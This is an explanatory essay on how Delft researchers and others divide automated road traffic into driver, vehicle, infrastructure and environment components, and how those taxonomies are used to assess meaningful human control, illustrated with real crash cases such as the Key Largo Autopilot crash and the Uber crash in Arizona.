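# Component taxonomies of automated road traffic and the assessment of human control

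## Automated driving and what it means for a person to control it

Driving automation is hardware and software that performs some or all of the driving of a road vehicle. In its simplest forms it holds a set speed or a distance to the car ahead, and in its most advanced form it carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. An automated car is part of a road automation system, which also includes the driver, the infrastructure and the environment of weather and other traffic. Researchers have drawn up component taxonomies of this system, which are ordered lists of its subsystems and their parts, to study which people control it and how well. Much of that work comes from engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) brings together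 the results of their project, which ran from 2017 to 2021.

A crash in Florida shows why it is hard to say what it means for a person to control an automated car. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steers and regulates speed, but Tesla tells drivers to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV on the shoulder (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon died. In August 2025 a jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). The trial judge let the verdict stand in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and in July the Washington Legal Foundation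 (2026) filed a brief supporting reversal.

The percentages divide the blame but don't establish who was in control of the car in the seconds before it hit the SUV. McGee sat in the driver's seat and could have braked, but he wasn't looking. The software was steering, and engineers at Tesla had decided long before which roads it would activate on and how it would check that the driver was paying attention.

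### The SAE levels

Most discussions of automated driving start from the six levels of the standard SAE J3016, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote the standard and issued a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

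The levels divide up what the standard calls the dynamic driving task, which is everything someone has to do in real time to move a vehicle through traffic. ISO and SAE list six parts: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Choosing a destination or a departure time is not part of the task.

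| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback if the automation cannot go on | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1, driver assistance | Automation does one, driver the other | Mostly driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial | Automation | Mostly driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional | Automation | Automation | Person in the car, on request | Limited conditions |
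| 4, high | Automation | Automation | Automation | Limited conditions |
| 5, full | Automation | Automation | Automation | Everywhere |

Automatic emergency braking leaves a car at level 0, because it acts only for a moment and the driver keeps driving. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance to the car ahead, is level 1. Tesla's Autopilot and BMW's Motorway Assistant are level 2. BMW's system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they have to stay attentive and ready to intervene. By July 2026, 70.5% of new passenger cars in China had level 2 features, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026).

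At level 3 the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, introduced in 2024, drove the car on motorways at up to 60 km/h while its owner read emails. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, February 2026) reported that BMW would drop the system that April. Mercedes-Benz had already shelved its own version, Drive Pilot, which worked at up to 95 km/h. Both makers went back to level 2, apparently because level 3 needs expensive sensors and works in few situations. BMW had charged €6,000 for Personal Pilot L3, compared with €1,450 for the package that contains the Motorway Assistant. Mercedes told WardsAuto, however, that its engineers were working on a future level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles per hour. China, meanwhile, is moving towards level 3. A pilot fleet of level 3 Arcfox cars has run on set routes around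 Beijing since January 2026, and People's Daily Online put its total at more than 150,000 km by mid-October.

Robotaxis are the main level 4 service. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicles News*, described a Waymo scheme that rewards riders in the San Francisco Bay Area for combining its driverless trips with public transport. Walford's December 2026 column reported a fully driverless service newly open on the Las Vegas Strip. Nobody sells a level 5 car. ISO and SAE give an imagined example, in which an owner sends an empty car to the airport to fetch the family.

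A feature's operational design domain is the set of road, weather and traffic conditions in which it is designed to work. For Personal Pilot L3 the domain was slow traffic on a motorway, and for a robotaxi it may be one part of one city. The main difference between levels 3 and 4 is what happens at the edge of the domain or after a fault. Suppose a level 3 car in a motorway jam comes upon a crash scene that it can't handle. It issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person in the seat, whom ISO and SAE call the fallback-ready user, then takes over and steers around the wreckage, or brings the car to a safe stop if that seems necessary. If nobody responds, the car may stop in its lane. A level 4 car has to reach a safe stop without help, for instance by switching on its hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder and parking. Some level 3 features can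 also do this when the shoulder is clear, but they remain level 3 because they can't do it every time.

The scale is of limited use for questions about control, for two reasons. First, a level describes the role that the designers intended for each party, regardless of what that party does. ISO and SAE state that a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". By that rule McGee was the driver throughout, but the rule does not address whether a person in his seat could be expected to keep watching. Second, the standard lists "control" among its deprecated terms, along with "autonomous" and "self-driving".

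### Michon's three levels of driving

Traffic psychology offers a finer account of what a driver does. In 1985 John Michon divided driving into three levels of decision. Strategic decisions concern the whole trip, such as taking the motorway to the airport instead of the coast road. Tactical decisions take seconds and concern manoeuvres, such as whether to overtake the lorry ahead. At the operational level the driver turns the wheel or presses a pedal, mostly without thinking, as in the small steering corrections that keep a car in its lane.

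ISO and SAE cite Michon and use the same three terms. Their dynamic driving task covers the operational and tactical levels but not the strategic one. Level 1 automates part of operational driving, level 2 automates both steering and speed, and from level 3 upward the automation also handles tactical decisions. Real products blur these distinctions somewhat. BMW's level 2 Motorway Assistant can propose a lane change and carry it out, and according to electrive the driver only needs to confirm it with a glance. A lane change is a tactical decision, and it isn't obvious how much of that decision still belongs to the driver.

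In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio compare a quite different idea of control with Michon's model because the model is very popular among engineers.

### Operational control and meaningful human control

In the everyday sense, whoever steers and brakes a car controls it. This is operational control, which means directly causing the vehicle's movement. Santoni de Sio and colleagues point out that the 1949 Geneva and 1968 Vienna conventions on road traffic rely on much the same notion. An advantage of this notion is that investigators can often establish who had control from the car's data. After a fatal crash in Texas, the driver said that the car had been on Autopilot (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down,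 which overrode Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

A robotaxi passenger has no operational control, yet it would be odd to conclude that no human controls the robotaxi. A person can also make the decisive input to a system and still control very little. This problem first came up in the debate over autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 and others argued that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) traces what is arguably the first official policy of this kind to a 2012 US Defense Department directive, which instead asks for appropriate levels of human "judgment". American officials thought "control" misleading, and gave the example of an operator who controls a weapon but exercises no judgment, pressing a button by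 reflex to approve every strike that a machine recommends.

Many governments accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had said exactly what it meant. Two philosophers at Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starting from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia who can't go into the street to help a stranger fails the first test, because the phobia stops them from acting on a reason they fully accept. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. The paper extends the "mechanism" to include machines and turns the two tests into conditions called tracking and tracing. A system has to meet both to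 be under meaningful human control, whoever is steering.

Tracking is the condition that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Good results so far don't establish tracking, because the condition also covers what the system would do in other circumstances. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it was detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A car that has never hit anything could have a similar defect. In 2016 a driver died when a car in automated mode mistook a white truck for sky.

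The people whose reasons count need not be in the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say they can include designers, legislators and policy-makers. They suggest that an automated car should always comply with the traffic rules that public authorities set, should follow some unwritten conventions of the road, and perhaps should ignore a driver's private interpretation of either. A car that won't exceed the speed limit when its owner is late for work may therefore still be tracking the relevant reasons. But the definition doesn't specify whose reasons are relevant, so people who disagree about that will disagree about whether a given car is under control, even if they agree on every fact about its behaviour.

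Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for what it does. The word comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. With automation, it may trace back to a different person, such as an engineer or a manager. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person have both kinds of understanding. In their example of how this can fail, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commander is responsible for its use, while commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody has both. The same split could arise in a level 2 car between engineers who know what the cameras miss and a driver who has agreed to supervise them but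 trusts them too much.

A system can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions without being good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, and is to blame because of that control. Later work at Delft split the two conditions into smaller parts so that analysts could assess human control of a particular car.

### Responsibility gaps, and doubts about them

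The split between programmers and commanders produces a responsibility gap, a case in which harm occurs and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes avoiding such gaps as the purpose of meaningful human control. Andreas Matthias raised the problem for machine learning in 2004, arguing that blame presupposes that someone could predict and control what happened, and that a program that learns makes both difficult. Santoni de Sio and colleagues use a wider classification with four kinds of gap. One concerns blame. Two concern people's ability to explain what a system did, either to those around them or, for public officials, to a public forum. In the fourth, people are unable to carry out their duties toward the system.

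Some philosophers think the problem is old, unimportant or imaginary. In a 2016 paper on military robots, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued that every engineered product has some tolerated rate of failure. If a robot fails more often than that, somebody built, approved or used it badly and deserves the blame. If it fails within the limit, nobody is to blame, and they saw nothing wrong with that. Daniel Tigard argued in 2020 that existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new machines.

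The Key Largo verdict gives these sceptics some support, since the jury found two parties responsible for a crash involving a partly automated car. Santoni de Sio and colleagues also concede part of the point about novelty, because one of the causes of gaps they list, the number of people involved in any large technical system, is much older than AI. Their better argument concerns what happens before a crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, not only that somebody can be blamed for it. A damages award six years later can do that only by making manufacturers more careful in future. Someone could accept everything Simpson and Müller say about blame and still want to know whether anybody was in a position to stop the car.

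### What counts as "the system"

Both conditions refer to "the system", and the assessment of human control depends heavily on what that term covers. ISO and SAE distinguish three actors: the human user, the driving automation, and the rest of the vehicle. They treat the road only as a condition under which a feature operates. Santoni de Sio and colleagues use the term far more broadly, to include drivers, policy-makers and traffic regulations as well as the technology.

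In the Key Largo crash, if the system is Tesla's software, then tracking depends on whether the software would respond to an SUV on the shoulder, and the relevant people are mostly engineers. If the system includes the driver, it also matters how long a person can supervise a car that rarely needs help. If it includes the road, the relevant people also include whoever designed the intersection and its signs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a car that can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. It might still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lanes, but the same car would not be on an ordinary street.

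The question "is this car under meaningful human control?" has no definite answer until someone specifies which parts of the driver, vehicle, infrastructure and environment belong to the system. Assessors need that specification before they can ask whose reasons each part responds to and who understands it.

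## The four subsystems, and the components of vehicle, infrastructure and environment

In *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, the Delft group (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) divided the road automation system into driver, vehicle, infrastructure and environment. They wanted vehicle makers, software developers and licensing authorities to be able to trace control of a car back to particular people. They focused mostly on the vehicle and the driver.

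Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, used the same four categories to model an automated car overtaking a cyclist on a city street. They listed the parts of each category that bear on control. For the driver, these are state, perception and decision-making. The table below lists the parts of the other three subsystems. The lists don't include what each part passes to the next, but most of this is clear from how cars and traffic lights ordinarily work.

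| Subsystem | Component | Examples given | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Primary sensors | Speedometer | The car's own speed, to driver and automation |
| Vehicle | Perception sensors | Radar, camera, ultrasonic | Objects and signals outside the car, to the automation |
| Vehicle | Connected information | Data from other vehicles and from infrastructure | Events that the car may be unable to see, to the automation |
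| Vehicle | Primary controls | Pedals, steering wheel, gears | The driver's inputs, to brakes, wheels and engine |
| Vehicle | Automation functions | Anti-lock brakes, adaptive cruise control, lane keeping | Commands, to brakes, wheels and engine |
| Infrastructure | Road geometry | None | Limits on speed and on lines of sight |
| Infrastructure | Intersection design | Number of lanes, stopping area for cyclists | The places where road users wait and cross |
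| Infrastructure | Road sensors | Loop detectors, motion sensors, cameras | The presence of road users, to the signal controller |
| Infrastructure | Traffic signals | Controller, radio link to vehicles, priority for vehicles | Right of way, to drivers and automation |
| Environment | Weather and other external conditions | Precipitation, wind | Changes in grip and visibility |

Calvert and Mecacci add that drivers and vehicles together form "traffic". Every car is then itself a driver and a vehicle, so an assessor can apply the same two lists to the car ahead. *Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2018) instead counts other vehicles as part of the surrounding environment, along with pedestrians and traffic lights. *DEV* (2025) has only three parts (driver, environment and vehicle). Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*,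 also describes the Delft components in three parts, as the human driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment.

Merging infrastructure with environment can obscure who has control, because people design and maintain junctions and traffic lights but not the weather. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) mention in a table note in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* that society's reasons are embedded in infrastructure, road signs and regulations. A stop sign, for example, is a public authority's decision about how drivers should behave at that spot. An assessor who files the sign under "environment", along with fog, could easily overlook the authority that put it there.

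### The vehicle

Primary sensors measure the car itself, and perception sensors measure its surroundings. Cameras can tell a red light from a green one, while radar can't but does measure distance and closing speed, and works in the dark. Ultrasonic sensors have a range of only a few metres, which is enough for parking. Calvert and Mecacci's examples do not include lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and is used on Waymo's robotaxis.

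Connected information reaches a vehicle by radio, so it doesn't depend on what the vehicle's own sensors can detect. Truck platoons, in which several trucks drive close behind one another, rely on it heavily. Each follower receives the leader's speed and acceleration directly. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci et al., 2018) describes a gap of 0.3 seconds between trucks, which is less than seven metres at 80 km/h. The driver of the second truck sees little except the back of the first, and a person can barely react in 0.3 seconds. When the lead driver brakes, the second truck brakes as well. The lead driver therefore has indirect operational control of the second truck, even though it has its own driver.

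The driver's pedals and steering wheel act on the same brakes and wheels as the automation. Calvert and Mecacci's examples of automation include adaptive cruise control, which is clearly driving automation, and anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking under hard braking. Anti-lock brakes are probably not driving automation in the SAE sense because, like automatic emergency braking, they act only for a moment. There is still a case for listing them, since they change what happens after the driver presses the brake pedal, and a list of everything between a decision and a movement should include them.

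Calvert and Mecacci also assume that the engine and transmission are present and working, and their lists have no entry for the brakes themselves. That seems fine for a model of overtaking, but an assessor of a real crash might need to add a mechanic who fitted the wrong brake pads.

The vehicle's components also overlap. In the 2020 list, radar and cameras are one component and the automation is another. In *Gaps in the control*, Calvert and colleagues define the automated driving control system as the control algorithms, the software and the related sensing hardware, so the radar belongs to the automation. The SAE standard *J3016 201806* (2018) treats the driving automation as separate from the rest of the vehicle, but notes that the two may share processors and operating code. If a shared processor fails, it isn't obvious whether the vehicle or the automation failed, and the two may come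 from different companies. None of these three definitions is wrong, but an assessor has to choose one before counting components or assigning people to them.

### The infrastructure

Road geometry and intersection design mostly affect a car without sending it information. A tight bend limits a car's speed and how far ahead a driver or camera can see. A waiting area in front of the cars puts cyclists where drivers can see them. Road sensors and signals do exchange information. A loop detector, a coil of wire under the asphalt that registers metal above it, can report a waiting car to the signal controller. The controller sets the lights, and in the city that Calvert and Mecacci imagine, it can also send their state to cars by radio. The signals can also give priority to a vehicle that transmits its presence to them.

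This list omits road markings and signs, although they could perhaps fit under intersection design. The omission is odd given the group's own analysis of three crashes in *Gaps in the control*. In one of them, in California in May 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car. Calvert and colleagues say the probable cause is that the car may have followed an unclear road marking, but they stress that nobody had confirmed this. If they are right, the list that two of them published the same year has no clear place for a component that contributed to one of these crashes.

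Tengilimoglu (2024), in *The Readiness of Road Network and Its Implications for Automated Vehicle Operations*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, reviewed the literature on roads for automated vehicles and produced a longer list of thirteen topics. Alignment, junctions and signals overlap with the Delft list. The others include the road surface, markings, lighting, drainage, bridges and tunnels, parking, and roadside equipment. The last is the assessment and maintenance of the road. Maintenance is an activity rather than a component, but it may be the most useful entry for assessing human control, because it links a defect such as a faded lane marking to the highway authority that hasn't repaired it.

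Tengilimoglu then collected responses from 168 experts in 29 countries and scored the roads of Leeds for their readiness for highly automated cars. Readiness varied widely, from highly structured roads with good support to areas that lacked it. An assessment therefore can't treat infrastructure as fixed even within a single city, because a car may have everything it needs on the ring road but lose some of it two streets later.

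### The environment

Calvert and Mecacci describe the environment as the urban setting together with external effects such as weather, but they do not itemise its components. Their model holds the weather constant, with no rain or wind strong enough to affect traffic. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it means that the environment, one of the four subsystems, has no effect in the model.

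Weather affects the other subsystems in at least two ways. Rain on a camera lens or low sun behind a traffic light degrades the sensor data that the automation receives, and low sun also makes it harder for the driver to see the light. Water on the road reduces grip, so the same pressure on the brakes slows the car less.

The environment can also contribute to a crash in which no component is faulty. In the crash mentioned earlier, in Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot mistook a white truck for sky and drove into the side of its trailer. According to the table in *Gaps in the control*, the perception sensors did not detect the trailer, but investigators found the system "to be working as designed". (Elsewhere in the same paper, Calvert and colleagues blame an impaired sensor, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.) If the table is right, an engineer checking the car part by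 part would have found nothing to repair, because the cause was the combination of a particular sensor, a white trailer and a bright sky. A component list can only prompt somebody to look for such combinations, while an operational design domain is meant to deal with them by excluding conditions that the automation can't handle.

### Where the components come from

Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that the taxonomy draws on state-of-the-art literature from many sources, of which they name eight. Three of these concern the subsystems described here. Amditis and colleagues (2012) wrote a handbook chapter on sensing and actuation (turning commands into physical movement) in intelligent vehicles. Ibañez-Guzman and colleagues (2012) covered autonomous driving, and Farah, Erkens and colleagues (2017) covered the road in *Infrastructure for automated and connected driving*. Most of the other five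 sources deal with drivers.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues don't attribute any component to a source. They also don't explain how the group selected its sources, or what it did when two of them divided the same thing differently. We can therefore only guess how these works match the table. Amditis and colleagues may account for the vehicle's sensors and controls, Ibañez-Guzman and colleagues for the automation functions, and Farah and colleagues for the infrastructure. Calvert and Mecacci simply take over the division from the 2019 paper.

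In the chapter used as the source for infrastructure, Farah and colleagues distinguish digital from physical infrastructure. They found considerable research on the digital side and very little on the physical side. To supplement this research, they held a brainstorming workshop with Dutch experts from several disciplines and drew up a detailed mind map. Bart van Arem co-wrote both the chapter and the 2019 taxonomy, so the Delft group was drawing partly on its own work. Agreement between the two works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be, though the overlap isn't a defect.

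It is clearer how other inventories of the same field were compiled. *State of Art on Infrastructure for Automated Vehicles* is based on web searches, journals, conference proceedings and contact with key people in the field. Tengilimoglu's thirteen topics come from what he calls a semi-structured systematic review, so someone who doubts that his list is complete can run a similar search. The practical way to test the Delft list is to check whether it has a place for everything that contributed to real crashes. The police car crash suggests that the infrastructure branch needs at least one more entry.

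Calvert and Mecacci would probably not object. They say they kept their wider framework of human control abstract because adding more branches introduces cross-connections and unproven theories. They consider a generic taxonomy unrealistic and offer a starting point from which an assessor picks the parts that a given case needs.

### The chain of control at a red light

The main use of the components is to reconstruct a chain of control, the sequence of people and components through which a decision becomes a movement of the vehicle. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021), in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*, give the example of a driver turning a steering wheel connected to a shaft and a rack, which changes the angle of the front wheels. They call this chain proximal, meaning close to the movement. Their example of a distal chain starts further back, with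 a designer who builds a car to obey a passenger's command to drive to a certain place.

Stopping at a red light involves all four subsystems. Suppose a person is driving towards a junction at 50 km/h while another car waits on the side street. A loop detector under the side street registers the waiting car and signals the controller. Following a timing plan that a traffic engineer wrote, the controller turns the main road's light yellow and then red. The driver sees the light, with a clarity that depends on the weather, decides to stop and presses the brake pedal. The brakes slow the wheels, and the grip between tyres and road slows the car. As it slows, the driver watches the stop line and adjusts the pressure on the pedal.

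Some assumed figures illustrate how much each link contributes to the stopping distance. If the driver takes one second to react, the car travels about 14 metres before the brakes act. If it then slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs another 19 metres to stop. On a wet road, where it can slow by only 3 metres per second every second, it needs 32 metres instead of 19. The car stops 13 metres further on even though the driver, the pedal and the signal are the same, and a model that holds the weather constant leaves out this difference.

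Now suppose that level 4 automation is driving the same car. Everything up to the controller stays the same. From there, a camera can detect the red lamp, or the controller can send the state of the light by radio. Software combines this with the car's speed from the primary sensors, calculates where to stop and sends a command to the brakes, without anyone touching the pedal. With the radio message, the car can start slowing before the light comes into view.

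The two routes can also disagree. Low sun may wash out the lamp, or a faulty transmitter may report green when the light is red. A human driver would deal with such a conflict on the spot. In the automated car, the response depends on choices that engineers made months or years earlier, perhaps without considering this junction. The decision has moved from the proximal chain to the distal one, which includes more people. The traffic engineer's timing plan is part of both versions, though hardly anyone would think of that engineer as having any control over a human-driven car.

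At level 2 both chains exist at once. Calvert and Mecacci describe the controller of a partially automated vehicle as an interaction between the automation and the driver. Basic adaptive cruise control responds to the car ahead but not to traffic lights. If the car ahead runs a red light, the automation will follow it, and the driver has to notice that their own car isn't slowing and brake in time.

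A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how such a chain can break. An Uber test car, a converted Volvo, hit a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle. According to *Gaps in the control*, the car's system detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact. At 1.3 seconds before the impact, it determined that the car needed to brake, but emergency braking was disabled, so no command reached the brakes. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene, but the system had no way to alert the operator that braking was necessary. The operator was distracted and intervened less than a second before the impact, too late to prevent it. Calvert and colleagues note that the system was operating without faults.

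The perception sensors registered the pedestrian in this case, and the brakes presumably worked, but the software lacked a link to the brakes and a link to the operator. Both links were missing because of people's choices, which an investigator could trace. A list of parts would not have revealed either gap, since every part was in the car.

### Cases that don't fit neatly

In a footnote to the truck platooning paper of 2018, Calvert and colleagues write that the system's boundaries are flexible and should take in all relevant components. They admit that "relevant" is a problematic criterion and ask readers to rely on an intuitive notion of it. Calvert and colleagues repeat the idea in 2021, writing that the system includes all relevant controllers, machines and infrastructures. Intuition works well enough for deciding whether a steering wheel or a traffic light is relevant, but less well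 for the following cases.

Cyclists are the first difficulty. Calvert and Mecacci, whose model is about overtaking a cyclist, added cyclists as extra actors in the traffic environment. A bicycle with a rider is arguably a vehicle with a driver, which would make it traffic, but most of the vehicle list doesn't apply to a bicycle, and nobody can send it a software command. Pedestrians, like the one in Arizona, have no vehicle at all. Calvert's 2025 framework has a better place for both. Its operational environment contains physical surroundings, which are mostly static, and external agents, who may interact with the automated vehicle or be indifferent to it. However, this puts people in the same subsystem as kerbs. That is harmless if the assessor only wants to know what the car must avoid, but not if the question is whose reasons the car should respond to, because cyclists clearly have reasons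 and kerbs don't.

Detailed digital maps are harder to place. A map can give the automation the position of a stop line before any camera detects it, so it works like a perception sensor. It may also arrive over a radio link, which would make it connected information. Tengilimoglu treats the availability of high-definition maps as a scenario for the road network, which puts them with the infrastructure. Each of these classifications seems defensible. For an assessment of human control, it is probably best to classify a map by who has to correct it when, for example, roadworks move a stop line. A map corrected by the highway authority then counts as infrastructure, and one corrected by the car's manufacturer counts as part of the vehicle, even though both might contain the same data.

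A remote operator who watches over a driverless car is a person with attention, perception and judgment, so the driver's list fits them fairly well. But they see only through the car's cameras, and everything they see and do passes through a wireless connection, which can add a delay that a driver looking through a windscreen doesn't have. Calvert places the remote controller or supervisor on the boundary between proximal and distal influence, but counts them as proximal because they can directly affect how the vehicle behaves. This is convincing for an operator who can stop or steer the car, but less so for one who oversees many cars and only suggests a route when one gets stuck. Santoni de Sio and colleagues add that remote control might relieve the person in the car of tasks they were not trained for, but create new and possibly more complex tasks for the operator.

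A software update is an event that changes a component, rather than a component itself, and it sometimes happens overnight without the driver doing anything. Calvert calls this explicit distal updating, because designers or regulators decide on the change from outside. The opposite is implicit proximal updating, in which a driver gains experience or a learning system improves through use. An assessment of a car in March may therefore be wrong in April even though its list of parts is identical. A careful assessor would record the software version next to the automation and check whether the driver knows what changed, since someone who learned the car's limits under the old version may now be mistaken about them.

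Updates also expose a larger gap, because the people who write them belong to none of the four subsystems. Calvert and Mecacci recognise that a full traffic system would include traffic laws, driver training and other regulatory and social aspects, but they call such a system enormously complicated and concentrate on individual vehicles. That choice is understandable for a model, but it fits poorly with the tracing condition, which often leads to a designer. Calvert's 2025 framework gives designers and manufacturers a subsystem, and does the same for government, regulators and society.

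The last case is automation that consists of a single learned network. Several developers now train one neural network to turn camera images directly into steering and speed commands. The camera and the steering are still separate entries on the list of components, but everything between them is one entry. In the Arizona crash, investigators could say that the system detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and decided on braking at 1.3 seconds, because detection and decision were separate steps. A single network may have no such steps to inspect, unless its developers train it to output what it has detected. Calvert and Mecacci set AI decision-making aside because their focus lay elsewhere. With such a network, much of the chain of control runs through the people who chose the training examples and through the examples themselves, which often come from human drivers who do not know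 that they took part.

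## The driver as a component, and the tasks left at each level of automation

The driver is the remaining subsystem, and automation changes it more than any other. Calvert and Mecacci list three components: the driver's attributes and state, such as stress, inattention and distraction; perception; and cognition and decision-making, which includes goals, plans, reasons and moral understanding.

For a driver approaching the red light, perception means seeing the light, and cognition means deciding to stop. The driver's state affects both. A tired driver may see the light late, and an angry one may see it in time but drive through anyway. Attributes are presumably traits that stay the same from one trip to the next, such as eyesight or years of experience, though Calvert and Mecacci's examples are all temporary states.

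This list is much coarser than the one for the vehicle. The speedometer and the pedals have separate entries, while a driver's travel plans and moral understanding share one. That is awkward for a method about human control, because tracking concerns people's reasons and tracing concerns their understanding of their own responsibility, and for a driver both fall under that single entry. The list also has no entry for movement. If a driver sees the light, decides to stop and presses the accelerator by mistake, the error is in the movement, not in the perception, the decision or the pedal.

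The components also overlap. The operator in the Arizona crash was distracted, which is a state, and so probably noticed the pedestrian too late, which is a failure of perception. An assessor could record the failure under either heading, but the choice affects what they recommend. An audible warning might have helped with perception, while reducing distraction would have required a different measure, such as shorter shifts or a second operator.

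### Where the driver's components come from

Four of the eight works that Santoni de Sio and colleagues name as sources for the taxonomy deal with drivers or with human abilities in general. The largest is *Driver Education Task Analysis* (1970), an American study of what drivers have to do. McKnight and Adams wrote it to give driving schools a list of behaviours to teach, because earlier attempts to evaluate driver education had lacked any explicit description of good driving.

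McKnight and Adams analysed the "transportation system", which they defined as the driver, vehicle, roadway, other traffic and natural environment. This division is close to the Delft one, which came about half a century later, but it treats traffic as a separate part. They chose this analysis over watching drivers because an observer would mostly see repetition and might never see the rare behaviours that matter most. The drivers might also respond wrongly, and nobody can observe how a driver perceives a cue.

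McKnight and Adams used some 600 publications to list nearly 1,300 features of this system that might require something of a driver, such as a curve, snow or the driver's own fatigue. They merged these into about 1,000 and worked out what each requires, alone and in combination. A snow-covered hill, for example, requires behaviour that neither a hill nor snow requires alone. A thousand features make almost half a million pairs, so they first ruled out whole categories that were unlikely to interact, and considered combinations of at most four. They ended up with more than 1,500 specific behaviours, such as "looks in rearview mirror" rather than "checks traffic behind".

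Because some of these behaviours matter far more than others, McKnight and Adams asked driving teachers, licensing officials, enforcement officers and fleet safety staff to rank them. Each evaluator received three groups of 25 behaviours, and four or five of them ranked each behaviour. The evaluators largely agreed.

The other three sources are narrower. Theologus and Fleishman (1971) classified human tasks by the abilities they require, such as fast reactions or precise movements, and had raters score tasks on a scale for each ability. Chandrasiri and colleagues (2016) used machine learning to classify drivers' skill from how they drove round bends. Körber and colleagues (2015) contributed to research on automated driving itself, which is largely about how alert people stay and how fast they take over.

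As with the other subsystems, we can only guess how these works fit together. Abilities and skill may have become "attributes", and alertness "state". McKnight and Adams's cues and responses are probably the basis for perception and decision-making. If so, the group left out the motor side of driving, which the sponsors of the 1970 study had explicitly asked for along with the perceptual and cognitive sides.

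### Skills, rules and knowledge

A list of components doesn't show how much a car still needs its driver once automation does some of the work. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) tried to work this out by counting. The same six authors later wrote the Delft synthesis.

They sorted what drivers do with a classification that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. Skill-based behaviour happens without conscious attention, as most steering does. Rule-based behaviour follows a rule or procedure that the person consciously recalls, such as giving way to traffic from the right at an unmarked junction. Knowledge-based behaviour is for unfamiliar situations. A driver whose car slides on ice for the first time has no routine for it and has to work out a response, usually by combining pieces of earlier experience.

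Michon's levels sort driving decisions by how much of the trip they concern, while Rasmussen's classes sort actions by how much thought the person has to give them. The same action can therefore change class. A learner changes gear by recalling each step, and a year later does it without noticing. If the person stops practising, the action can come to need more thought again, and Heikoop and colleagues' main argument depends on this.

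They chose Rasmussen's scheme because it treats people as pursuing goals instead of simply turning inputs into outputs, which suits the tracking condition. They accept that another classification, such as Michon's, might have revealed different problems.

### The count

Heikoop and colleagues set up a grid of six SAE levels by three kinds of behaviour and estimated how many behaviours a driver needs in each of the 18 cells. Their baseline is someone who has just passed a driving test in a European country. They chose a novice over an average or ideal driver because a novice has the minimum anyone needs to drive legally.

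For skills at level 0, they used a 2006 list from a working group of CIECA, an international association of driving-test authorities. They extracted 128 separate skills from it, from checking tyre pressure to merging into traffic. For rules, they used the 1968 Vienna Convention, including its 2014 amendments. They found 37 articles that concern drivers of motor vehicles, with 151 main rules, or 254 once they split these into sub-rules. The rules range from a general duty not to endanger others to specific requirements on the size of a load.

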